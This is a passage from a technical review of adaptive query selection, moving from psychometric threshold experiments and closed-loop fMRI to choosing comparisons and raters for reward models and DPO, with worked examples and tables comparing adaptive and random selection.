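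The experimenter doesn't know a and b beforehand, so she has to choose the delay that best separates the models given what she has learned so far. After each test, Sanchez and colleagues update the probability of each model and its parameters, then choose the delay that minimises an approximate bound on the chance of picking the wrong model. They stop when one model reaches a probability of 0.95. They warn that it may not be possible to optimise one experiment for both choosing a model and estimating parameters.

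### When the observer lapses

In *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, Bak and Pillow (2018) tested what happens when the model of the observer is wrong. They simulated an observer who judges whether a stimulus is moving up, down, left or right. On each trial, a program chose one of 441 stimuli, either at random or by expected information gain. When the observer never lapsed, 50 to 60 adaptive trials gave as small an error as 100 random ones.

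They then made the observer lapse on 20% of trials. Adaptive selection still clearly beat random selection when the model allowed for lapses, but did worse than random selection when the model left them out.

The reason is that a model without lapses attributes every stray answer to the observer's perception. It treats an error on an easy stimulus as evidence that the curve is shallow or the boundary lies elsewhere, and the program chooses the next stimuli accordingly. With the model that allowed for lapses, the program included some easy trials, which mostly reveal how often the observer lapses. Allowing for lapses had almost no downside when there were none, and Bak and Pillow recommend doing it by default.

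The failure depends on the lapse rate. Bak and Pillow describe a 20% rate as more typical of rodents, and about 5% or less as typical of people in well-designed experiments. At those lower rates, adaptive selection still tended to beat random selection even with the wrong model. The warning therefore applies more to rating campaigns with careless raters.

Bak and Pillow also reanalysed more than 10,000 answers from macaques that had reported the direction of moving dots. When the program chose which recorded trials to use first, it needed fewer of them to reach a given accuracy than when the order was random. The monkeys hardly ever lapsed, so this reanalysis supports the claim that adaptive selection needs fewer trials but doesn't test the failure caused by lapses.

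The timing of a lapse also matters, because the experimenter presents different pulses early and late. At first she doesn't know where the threshold is, so many of her pulses are far from it. For any given pulse, a wrong answer carries the same weight on trial 1 as on trial 100, because the posterior is a product of likelihoods and doesn't depend on their order.

Suppose a volunteer in the same pulse experiment has a threshold of 0.1. He would feel the opening pulse of 0.30 about 98% of the time, but his attention slips and he says no. The probability that his threshold is 0.1 falls to 0.007, whereas a "yes" would have raised it to 0.393. The experimenter now searches in the wrong place. If he feels each of the next seven pulses, as such a volunteer will more often than not, they are 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and 0.1 becomes the most probable threshold only after the seventh.

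Suppose instead that he answers the first two pulses correctly and slips on the third, when the experimenter has already come down to 0.15. Even with a threshold of 0.1, he would miss this pulse 27% of the time, so his "no" is not very surprising. The probability that his threshold is 0.1 drops from 0.63 to 0.38. She presents 0.15 again, and a single "yes" raises that probability to 0.66.

Early lapses therefore do the most harm, because they contradict the truth more strongly and misdirect the trials that follow. Seven trials is a large part of a 25-trial test. If the experimenter had assumed random answers on a tenth of trials, 0.1 would still have had a probability of 0.026 after the first "no", nearly four times as much. A rater's misclick on one of the first few queries poses a similar danger, because the designer still knows little about her.

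### Closed-loop brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain. Researchers normally choose a task and look for the regions that respond. In *The Automatic Neuroscientist*, Lorenz, Monti and colleagues (2016) instead chose a pattern of brain activity and let a program search for the stimulus that best produced it, analysing the scans as they came in.

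In their first study, seven people had two runs each. The program could combine ten levels of video, from a black screen to a street scene, with ten levels of sound, from silence to a spoken sentence. In one run the target was high activity in a visual region and low activity in an auditory one, and the other run reversed this. The researchers knew from earlier work that the best combinations should be video without sound for the first target and sound without video for the second. In 11 of the 14 runs, the program settled on the expected combination within ten minutes. It settled on a slightly wrong one in another run and did not settle in the remaining two.

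The first study used stochastic approximation, although people sometimes cite this work as a success for Bayesian methods. The program tried two combinations, compared the responses and moved toward the better one, without modeling the whole range of combinations.

The second study did use a Bayesian method, with five new people and 361 combinations. After each observation, the program updated its prediction for every combination, including untried ones, on the assumption that similar stimuli produce similar responses. Each run took 6.3 minutes and sampled 19 combinations, about 5% of the total. With all the runs combined, the estimated best combination was on average about one and a half grid steps from the expected one.

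This method, Bayesian optimization, also starts from a prior and updates after each observation, but unlike the designs described so far, it looks for the condition with the highest response. Lorenz and colleagues chose each new stimulus by its expected improvement, the average amount by which it should beat the best result so far. A stimulus whose response is poorly known but almost certainly weak has a low expected improvement, though it could still have a high expected information gain.

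Lorenz, Violante and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociating frontoparietal brain networks with neuroadaptive Bayesian optimization*, wanted to separate two networks, one dorsal and one ventral, that overlap in space and become active together in many tasks. Ten people had two runs each, in which a Bayesian optimization program chose among 16 mental tasks to find those that activated the dorsal network more than the ventral one. An earlier meta-analysis had pointed to card sorting and to counting or calculation. The program instead chose a planning puzzle called the Tower of London and a deductive reasoning task for over 30% of the samples each, and no other task exceeded about 10%. Every run started without data from earlier runs, so the agreement between runs counts as replication.

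But the researchers could not use the same data to determine which tasks best activate the ventral network, because the program had largely avoided those tasks. They had to run another experiment with a new target. They describe the uneven sampling as a basic limit on how the first results can be interpreted.

*AutoNeuro* (Sherwood, Haydock and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolbox for this approach. By default, it scores each task by adding the predicted response to κ times the standard deviation of that prediction, then picks the task with the highest score. If task A has a prediction of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and task B has 1.0 with 0.8, then a κ of 3 gives scores of 2.3 and 3.4, and the toolbox picks B. A κ of 1 gives 2.1 and 1.8, and it picks A. The toolbox starts with a large κ and reduces it during the session, so it explores first and later concentrates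 on the best task. A designer who wanted accurate estimates for both tasks would pick B at either value of κ, as long as the measurements were equally noisy.

In the demonstration, four people each had two ten-minute sessions with five tasks, which ranged from fast finger tapping through rest to a flashing checkerboard. The program moved towards the checkerboard when the target was visual activity and towards tapping when it was motor activity. Processing took at most about 15% of the one second between scans. Sherwood and colleagues note that longer task blocks give less noisy measurements but leave time for fewer tasks in a session.

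Finding the best of a set of responses is an optimization problem, like the search for the best task, but training a reward model requires estimation because the model must also give bad responses low scores. If a team mostly asks raters about the best responses, it will know as little about the bad ones as Lorenz and colleagues knew about the ventral network.

### Keeping the observer stable

All these methods assume that the person in the laboratory stays the same during the test. Bak and Pillow leave it to further research whether this holds even for well-trained observers. Laboratories do a good deal to make it more plausible:

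- Volunteers practise first, since people get better at a task while doing it.
- Sessions are short. The researchers behind *Processing of translational, radial and rotational optic flow in older adults* chose QUEST because long tests are difficult with older people. They set a maximum of 64 trials, which earlier work had found enough for robust thresholds in most circumstances. In the first Automatic Neuroscientist study, Lorenz and colleagues ended a run as soon as the program had settled on a combination, and after ten minutes at the latest, to keep it comfortable.
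- Volunteers get breaks. Lorenz and colleagues followed each ten-second stimulus with ten seconds of black screen and divided the scanning into separate runs.
- The experimenter controls the stimulus and changes only a few of its properties. To keep people from getting used to the sentences, Lorenz and colleagues picked two out of four at random for each run.
- She can control how people answer, too. Baek and Park's volunteers could respond only during a brief signal, which fixed the time they took. In one version of their test, Lesmes and colleagues told observers before each trial whether to be strict or lax.

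Some experimenters also insert catch trials, questions with a known answer, to check whether the observer is still paying attention. The model can also account for changes in the observer. Bak and Pillow suggest adding earlier stimuli and answers as predictors of the next answer, and a newer method, quick Change Detection, allows the threshold to change during the test.

Experimenters have less control when people rate text. They can make a pulse stronger without changing anything else, but two responses from a language model usually differ in many ways at once, and reading them takes much longer than feeling a pulse. Even in the scanner, these precautions were not always enough. Most volunteers in the second Automatic Neuroscientist study had four runs, lasting about 25 minutes in total, and the program came closer to the expected answer in the first two than in the last two. Lorenz and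 colleagues suggest that people had got used to the stimuli, or were tired or bored.

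## Selecting comparisons for a reward model

A threshold experiment estimates a few numbers about one person, while a reward model for text has thousands of weights. Some problems in robotics fall between the two in size. A robot shows its owner two ways of doing a task, and she picks the one she prefers. Each movement's score is a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, and the robot estimates the weights from her choices.

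### Volume removal

Volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues used in 2017, was a popular rule for choosing the next pair. When the designer multiplies her prior by the likelihood of an answer, the products add up to less than 1, and the difference is the volume that the answer removes. In the three-case example where the rater said A was better, the products added up to 0.5, so that answer removed half the volume.

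Suppose the designer predicts that the person will pick A with probability p. An "A" leaves a total of p and removes 1 − p, and a "B" removes p. The expected volume removed is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is never more than 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 when p is one half.

Bıyık and colleagues noticed that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under this criterion, even though the answer gives no information about what the person wants from the robot. She picks either option with probability one half whatever her preferences, so p is 0.5 and the expected volume removed is 0.5, the maximum for any pair. The same proof works for K options, where the maximum is 1 − 1/K and K copies of one movement reach it.

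Volume removal nevertheless worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to imperfect search. A program searching continuous movements for the best pair usually stops at a local maximum, and some local maxima are informative.

The formula depends only on the designer's prediction p, so volume removal has the same weakness as choosing by predictive uncertainty. The table applies the formula to the three queries about sources and brevity and to a pair of identical responses.

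| Query | Designer's prediction | Expected volume removed | Expected information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: long with citations, or short without | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| B: one more citation and one more sentence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.029 |
| C: concise and sourced, or rambling | 0.945 | 0.104 | 0.032 |
| Two identical responses | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

### Questions that people can answer

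Information gain assigns zero value to a choice between identical options, because the answer would be just as uncertain if the designer knew the person's preferences perfectly. It assigns almost a full bit to a question that splits the plausible preferences in half, if each half implies a nearly certain answer. The person finds such a question easy whichever half she belongs to, so Bıyık and colleagues needed no separate term for ease. Their method takes about as much computation as volume removal.

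Here "easy" means only that the model of the person predicts a confident answer under each plausible set of preferences. Choosing between two ten-page reports can be easy in this sense even if reading them takes half an hour. Bıyık and colleagues account for this kind of effort by subtracting a cost from the gain. In one version, the cost is lower when one feature differs much more than any other, because the person can then see what the question is about. A pair that differs by 1.5 in speed and 0.2 in height therefore has a lower cost than one that differs by 1.5 in speed and 1.4 in height.

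They also tried a third answer, "about equal". A number δ sets how large a difference must be before the person notices it:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (r_A − r_B)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

With δ at 1, the value in their experiments, a person facing two equally good options says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. If A is better by 2, the person picks A 73% of the time, picks B 5% of the time and says "about equal" 22% of the time. With this third answer available, identical options no longer maximise volume removal. Choosing questions by information gain still led to faster learning in all four of their simulated tasks, with or without the third answer.

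They then tested both methods on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a driving simulation and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real Fetch robot. Each received 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. After every question they rated how easy the choice had been and said whether they could tell the options apart.

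Participants found the information gain questions easier in all three settings. Volume removal gave them several pairs they could not tell apart, and in the two simulations it gave them significantly more of these than information gain did. At the end of each simulation, participants also compared two movements, each optimised for the weights one method had learned, and on average they preferred the one from information gain.

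These results are good evidence that information gain is better than volume removal for people as well as simulated users. They are weaker evidence about whether people stay the same, because the researchers had participants rank the features first to encourage consistent preferences. The ranking probably made the first fixed-rater assumption more accurate, but it may also have shaped the preferences that the questions then measured. The participants also didn't answer any randomly chosen questions for comparison.

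### Disagreement between copies of a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used neural networks as reward models, so they could not keep a simple posterior over a few weights. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, a fixed lapse rate λ of 0.1.

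To choose the pairs, the researchers trained three copies of the reward model, each on a different random resample of the raters' answers. The copies should agree where the answers provide enough evidence to predict the winner, but may disagree elsewhere. The researchers drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, used each copy to predict the winners, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

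*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) measures this disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is now the share of copies that favour the first option. With three copies the result can only be 0 or 2/9, and it ignores how confident each copy is. Suppose the copies put the probability of A at 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 for one pair, and at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 for another. The copies split two to one on each pair, so both pairs score 2/9. If the designer treats the copies as three equally likely settings of θ, the expected information gain is 0.0003 bits for the first pair and 0.84 bits for the second. Using the variance of the probabilities would separate the two pairs.

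Christiano and colleagues compared choosing queries by disagreement with choosing them at random, and found that using disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. A program answered the queries in these tests and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so rater mistakes cannot explain the result. The researchers called their measure a crude approximation and said they would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information. In later work, *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that choosing by disagreement helped in some tasks and made no difference in others, and *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs.

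Christiano and colleagues got a clearer result from another test, in which they collected all the answers at the beginning of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. A team therefore has to keep asking questions while its AI system improves, which makes the campaign longer and gives raters more time to change.

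### Candidates, features and batches

Two answers to a question can differ in accuracy, tone, length and many other features. Nobody can list all the relevant ones in advance, so designers take the features from a neural network. A language model first turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Shen and colleagues feed the embeddings into a small network with three hidden layers and use the outputs of the last hidden layer as the features.

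One round of their procedure goes as follows:

1. Draw 500 prompts at random, with ten stored responses to each. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so there are 22,500 possible comparisons within prompts.
2. Sample a pool of candidate pairs. When comparing responses to different prompts, they sample 20,000 of the millions of possible pairs.
3. Compute the features of each candidate, and use the current reward model to estimate the probability p that the first response wins.
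4. Score the candidates and select a batch of 125 to 1,000 pairs.
5. Collect the answers, retrain the whole reward model, and start again.

A designer who wants a posterior over the weights has to approximate it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a normal distribution centered on the most probable weights. The spread of that distribution depends on the curvature, which is how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from the center. The curvature is a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, so the paper computes it only for the last layer, where about 512 weights need about 262,000 entries. A matrix for all of the roughly 70 million weights in the small language model used in the experiments would need about 5 quadrillion.

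In logistic regression, this curvature is the Fisher information plus a term from the prior. D-optimality and the Laplace approximation therefore use the same matrix, though possibly for different purposes. Cercola and colleagues draw one set of weights at random from the posterior and take the response that scores highest under those weights. They pair it with another strong response, the response whose chance of winning is most uncertain, or one that balances strength and uncertainty. Because every comparison includes a response that currently looks strong, bad responses are poorly measured.

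Restricting the posterior to the last layer leaves out uncertainty about the features. If no feature tracks factual accuracy, the model cannot learn from raters' answers how much they value it, however narrow the posterior becomes. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs informative features. Retraining the whole network after each batch can improve the features, but it can also change what each last-layer weight represents from one round to the next.

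### Fisher information across prompts

Shen and colleagues select the batch that maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. They also test a version that first adds the information from earlier answers. Suppose earlier answers gave 2 units of information about length and 0.25 about citations, and one more pair would add 0.25 to whichever feature it tests. A pair about length gives a determinant of 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.56, and a pair about citations gives 2 × 0.5, or 1, so the designer should ask about citations. If she ignored the earlier information, she would plan every batch as if both features were equally unknown.

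Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules. One picks the pairs closest to 50–50, another picks the pairs with the largest predicted difference in score, and a third spreads out the feature differences without considering p. They used prompts from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The two D-optimal rules needed the fewest answers to rank new responses well and varied least between runs. Both did better with smaller batches. Retraining on 10,000 answers took only a few minutes, so Shen and colleagues recommend small batches and frequent retraining. In the published version of this work, *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) describe the aim as varied comparisons between responses with moderately different scores.

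They found a further gain from allowing comparisons across prompts, in which a rater judges whether one response answers its question better than another response answers a different one. Since only differences in score affect a choice, comparisons within a prompt cannot place different prompts on a common scale. Comparing a tax answer with a poem links the two scales, and pairs from different prompts also tend to differ more in their features. All eight rules became more efficient, and the rule that picks pairs near 50–50 improved most.

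However, existing reward models supplied the answers in all these experiments, and Shen and colleagues treated the models' scores as the truth. A reward model can score a tax answer against a poem as easily as it can score two tax answers, but a person may find that comparison confusing and answer it less reliably, which means a lower β. Since the information from an answer is proportional to β² p(1 − p) d², halving β exactly cancels the benefit of doubling the feature difference d. The experiments show that cross-prompt comparisons help if raters answer them as reliably as other comparisons, but testing whether they do requires human raters.

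### Settling which response is better

A designer who uses D-optimality tries to learn all the weights well. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead aim to identify the better response in every pair in the pool. For that goal, a confidence interval's location matters as well as its width.

Suppose the designer estimates a score difference of 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair of responses and 0.2 ± 0.6 for another. The first interval is wider, but it runs from 0.5 to 3.5, so the designer already knows which response is better. The second runs from −0.4 to 0.8, so either response could be better. Zhao and Jun's simpler method chooses the pair with the greatest remaining uncertainty, which they define as the half-width of the interval minus the size of the estimated difference. That is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second, so the designer asks about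 the second.

Their other method plans a whole allocation of queries. For each pair, it divides the standard error of the difference in score by the size of the true difference, and it chooses the allocation that minimizes the largest of these ratios. Because the true differences are unknown, the designer works in rounds, using her current estimates in their place and dropping pairs once she has settled them.

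Zhao and Jun prove an upper bound on how many answers this method needs. The bound is instance-dependent, meaning that it depends on the particular pool and on what the raters want. Earlier guarantees covered the worst case, so they gave the same figure for a pool of obvious choices as for a pool of near-ties. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that must be reliable on every such problem. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the main term of their upper bound is at most a constant times this lower bound. The constant is about 2.8 if the largest difference in score is 3, and about 19 if it is 5.

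Zhao and Jun prove that the simpler method has an advantage in a special case. Suppose 100 pairs each depend on a different weight, and the true difference is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. A designer who always picks the pair with the widest interval keeps asking about all 100 until she has settled the hardest, which takes a number of answers proportional to 100/0.1², or 10,000. With Zhao and Jun's rule, she drops the easy pairs early and needs a number proportional to 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

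The general guarantee requires two conditions that a rating campaign may not meet. No pair in the pool can be an exact tie. The designer must also ask raters every query from the main rounds a second time and fit the final reward model to the new answers, because the confidence interval formula is valid only for queries fixed in advance. This roughly doubles the number of answers from those rounds. It also relies heavily on the third fixed-rater assumption, since a rater who remembers her first answer and repeats it adds no new information.

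Zhao and Jun's advice seems to conflict with that of Bıyık and colleagues, since people find near-ties the hardest questions to answer. With β at 1 and a true difference of 0.2, a rater picks the better response 55% of the time. A designer relying only on answers about that pair would need nearly 400 independent ones to establish which response is better with 95% confidence. A model with shared features needs fewer because answers about other pairs help. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on the aim. Misordering two nearly equal responses does little harm if the aim is a high average score, but it counts as a full error if the aim is to rank every pair correctly.

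Zhao and Jun tested their simpler method on recorded answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, choosing pairs in batches of 50. It predicted preferences more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well at first but then improved little. Picking the pairs closest to a tie started slowly and later caught up. The dataset holds one fixed answer per pair, so these tests could not show what happens when a rater answers a near-tie differently the second time.

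### Choosing the rater as well as the query

In all these methods the designer chooses the question and accepts an answer from whichever rater is free. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the question and the rater together. They give each rater a separate β for each topic. At each step they consider every combination of a candidate pair and a rater, select the one that most increases the determinant of the information matrix, obtain the answer, and update the weights.

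They don't need to compute a new determinant for each combination. By a standard identity, one more answer multiplies the determinant by

1 + β² p(1 − p) v

where v is the current variance of the estimated difference in score. The designer wants a pair whose difference is still uncertain and a rater whose answer will be informative about it.

Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable rater is not always the most informative. The table compares β² p(1 − p) for two raters.

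| Estimated difference in score | Rater with β = 1 | Rater with β = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 1.342 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.022 |

On the close pair, the more reliable rater is almost six times as informative as the other. On the lopsided pair, she almost always picks the better response, whether it is better by 2 or by 3, so we learn little about the size of the gap from her answer. The other rater picks the worse response about 12% of the time, and we can estimate the gap from how often that happens.

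Liu and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 raters, 10,000 candidate pairs and 1,000 answers. The average error in the weights was 1.25 when they chose both pair and rater, 1.48 when they chose only the pair, and 2.16 when they chose only the rater. They also tried choosing the 100 pair-rater combinations with the highest individual scores at each step. This ignores overlap within the batch, but the error rose only to 1.35, and the computing time fell from about 1,000 seconds to 18.

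They then used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, with 3,072 features and a budget of 5,000 answers. There were too few answers to estimate β for each person and topic, so they sorted the people into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics. They used the resulting reward models to pick the best of two to four responses to each question, and looked up the scores that people had given the selected responses. With batches of 50, the average score was 69.7 when they chose both the pair and the rater, 69.3 when they chose only the rater, and 68.4 when they chose only the pair. Choosing the rater mattered more than choosing the pair, which is the reverse of the simulation. The differences are statistically significant but small.

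The method assumes that all raters judge by the same scores and differ only in accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that non-lawyers should help rate answers about law, and their proof supports this if non-lawyers want the same things as lawyers but choose less consistently. If non-lawyers want something else, such as plainer language, the model represents their disagreement as inconsistency (a low β). The designer would then select these raters for the wrong reasons and learn nothing about what they want.

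Their theory also assumes that every β is known and constant. In the PRISM test, they estimated the values from recorded answers and then held them fixed. In another simulation, they added random errors of up to 3 to true values between 0 and 2, and the method remained stable. All those errors were overestimates, and none represented a β that falls as a rater tires. Representing that decline requires a model that lets raters change. A tired rater with a good record will keep receiving the close comparisons that require the most care until someone re-estimates her β.

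### A threshold experiment and a rating campaign

The same formulas serve in the laboratory and in a rating campaign, but the conditions differ.

| | Threshold experiment | Reward-model campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | One to four: threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate | Hundreds to thousands of weights, sometimes with a β for each rater and topic |
| Answers per person | About 25 to several hundred, in one or a few sessions | From a few to several thousand, pooled with other people's answers |
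| Answers per parameter | About 25 for a single threshold | Fewer than two in the PRISM test |
| Repeated items | The same strengths return many times | Usually none |
| Control of stimuli | The experimenter sets the strength and holds the rest constant | The designer picks from texts that differ in many ways at once |
| Delay between answer and next choice | Usually seconds | Until a batch of 50 to 1,000 answers is complete and the model retrained |
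| What counts as truth | The known stimulus, and a longer test of the same person | Other human answers, or the scores of another reward model |

A change in the rater is hard to detect mainly because items are not repeated. If a rater answers the same question differently in March and in May, the question cannot be the cause. But one repeat is not enough, because even a stable rater contradicts herself on 39% of repeats when β is 1 and the difference in score is 1. The analyst needs many repeats to distinguish a change from ordinary inconsistency, spaced far enough apart that the rater does not answer from memory.

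Not knowing the true scores is almost as serious. A volunteer with a threshold of 0.3 milliamperes and a slope of 20 feels a pulse of 0.5 milliamperes about 98% of the time. If he misses two in a row, the experimenter can reasonably suspect that his attention has lapsed or his threshold has moved, because she knows how strong the pulses were. Two surprising answers from a rater could equally mean that the reward model's scores are wrong. With fewer than two answers per weight, the model can often fit a change in the rater by adjusting the weights, so the analyst sees no misfit.

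Adaptive selection makes it harder to tell whether a rater has changed, because later queries differ from earlier ones. If a rater seems less consistent in the last week, she may be tired, or the designer may have started sending her more closely matched pairs. Pooling answers from many raters creates a similar ambiguity, because replacing half of them can shift the pooled preferences even if no individual has changed.

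The delay is less of an obstacle to checking, because the analyst can still compare early and late answers if she has recorded when each one arrived. But the check happens later, so a rater who becomes careless at the start of a batch may answer hundreds more queries before anyone looks.

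## Testing adaptive selection against random selection

Picking queries at random requires no model of the rater and almost no computation. A random sample also resembles the pool it came from, which protects against active learning bias, the extra error that adaptively selected data can cause when the model is wrong. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether adaptive selection reaches the same result with fewer answers than random selection from the same pool.

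### No consistent gain over random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compares adaptive and random selection when training language models with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes preferred responses more probable directly, without a separate reward model. A response's score is the change in the log of its probability since the start of training, times a constant. If training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another, their scores differ by log 4, or 1.39, times that constant.

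The four models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the three settings were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The model being trained generated all candidate responses. The judges that labelled the chosen pairs ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, through the stronger Skywork and the safety-trained Beaver, to three versions of GPT-5. Random and adaptive selection received the same number of labels, and each combination ran three times.

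The adaptive rule first kept the prompts on which the model was most uncertain about what to write, then took from those the pairs with the largest difference in score. This differs from selecting by expected information gain, because the answer to such a pair is very informative only if the model is badly wrong about it.

The main measure was the win rate, how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to that of the model before DPO. Random selection gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of setting, model and judge. With GPT-5 as the judge of instruction following, random selection reached 0.547 and adaptive selection 0.490, slightly worse than no DPO. Adaptive selection's four largest leads were due to random-selection runs that had gone wrong, losing 9 to 13 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks.

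Such collapses can be hard to see in the win rate. In one case, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from an average of 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate under Beaver rose above 0.70, presumably because an empty response is harmless. Oh and colleagues see the clearest benefit of adaptive selection in fragile runs, where it seemed to prevent collapse. The table gives the average change in benchmark accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

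| Setting, model and judge | Random | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | −9.55 (15.90) | +0.06 (0.36) |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | −12.35 (14.08) | −0.39 (0.84) |
| Instruction following, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | +1.11 (0.57) | −9.42 (18.90) |
| Instruction following, Gemma-2B, Skywork | −9.63 (17.11) | −9.40 (16.83) |

The first two rows support the claim, but in the third only adaptive selection collapsed, and in the fourth both adaptive and random selection did. With three runs each, a single bad run can produce any of these averages. The protection may be real for some models on some tasks, but it isn't dependable.

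Adaptive selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection, at 181 seconds per cycle of querying and training compared with 9. If a GPU rents for four dollars an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents. That is small compared with the price of a human answer, at a dollar or more, but many times the price of an AI judgment, at less than a cent.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule, two source datasets and no model above 7 billion parameters. Their result is good evidence against that rule in online DPO, but much weaker evidence against D-optimality or expected information gain.

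### Two studies with gains

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, also trained with DPO on responses from the current model, but chose pairs differently. For each candidate pair, they computed a gradient, which describes how the difference in score would change if the model's weights changed slightly. They favoured pairs whose gradients pointed in directions that earlier pairs covered poorly. This is close to D-optimality without the p(1 − p) term.

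Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, using summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions. In each round, a selection rule chose 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs. They compared ActiveDPO with random selection and two earlier adaptive rules, APO and APLP. ActiveDPO generally produced responses with the highest average reward, although in one case the methods had converged by the last round. They show the gains as curves and do not report how many labels the method saves.

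APLP relies on large predicted differences in score, much like the rule that Oh and colleagues tested, and it did worse than random selection on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues suggest that APLP works early on, when many confident predictions are wrong and the answers correct them. Later, most confident predictions are right, so the answers add little.

The outcome measure is weak because the reward models that labelled the pairs also scored the results. For the long answers, Lin and colleagues used the same DeBERTa model that gave some of Oh and colleagues' runs win rates above 0.9 even though those runs lost accuracy. Lin and colleagues report no separate test of general ability.

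Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, did use separate benchmarks. They drew candidate responses from 30 language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, chose one pair per prompt, and had a large language model judge it. They used the resulting dataset to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and to train a reward model.

Their rules use a score and a margin of error for each response. Suppose the scores are 3.0 ± 0.2 for response A, −1.0 ± 0.2 for B and 0.5 ± 1.0 for C. InfoMax selects the pair whose outcome is least certain. Here that is B and C, because the probability that C wins could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.94. DeltaUCB, the researchers' own rule, selects the pair with the largest plausible gap in scores. Here that is A and B, which could differ by as much as 4.4.

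The table shows the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 after fine-tuning, or at least 0.02 for reward models.

| Rule | Pair it picks | After fine-tuning | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The least certain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | The best responses under two random draws of plausible scores | +0.023 | +0.224 |
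| MaxMinLCB | A safe favourite and its most dangerous rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | The best response under one draw and the worst under another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | Always a 32-billion- and a 0.6-billion-parameter model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For fine-tuning, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset built without adaptive selection.

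DeltaQwen did best after fine-tuning, even though it uses no labels and instead assumes that the larger model's response is better. DPO seems to need a clear difference in quality between the two responses, and a designer can get that without learning anything about a rater. The three older adaptive rules did worse than random selection because they selected pairs by other criteria.

### Why the results differ

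The pool probably explains a good deal of this. Selection can help much only if some pairs are far more useful than others. If every pair in a pool is worth between 0.08 and 0.12 bits, with an average of 0.10, even a perfect rule gains at most a fifth over random selection. If nine pairs in ten are worth 0.01 bits and the tenth is worth 0.50, random selection averages 0.059 bits per pair, and a perfect rule can get over eight times as much. Responses from one small model to the same prompt may resemble the first pool, and responses from 30 models of very different sizes may resemble the second. Melikidze and colleagues did not test their rules on the first kind of pool, and Oh and colleagues did not test theirs on the second.

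Oh and colleagues also suggest pretraining as an explanation, since a pretrained model may need so little steering that any reasonable set of pairs will do. Lin and colleagues likewise expect the differences between rules to shrink in larger models. But the 8-billion-parameter model that Melikidze and colleagues trained was also well pretrained and still gained a lot from selection, so strong pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

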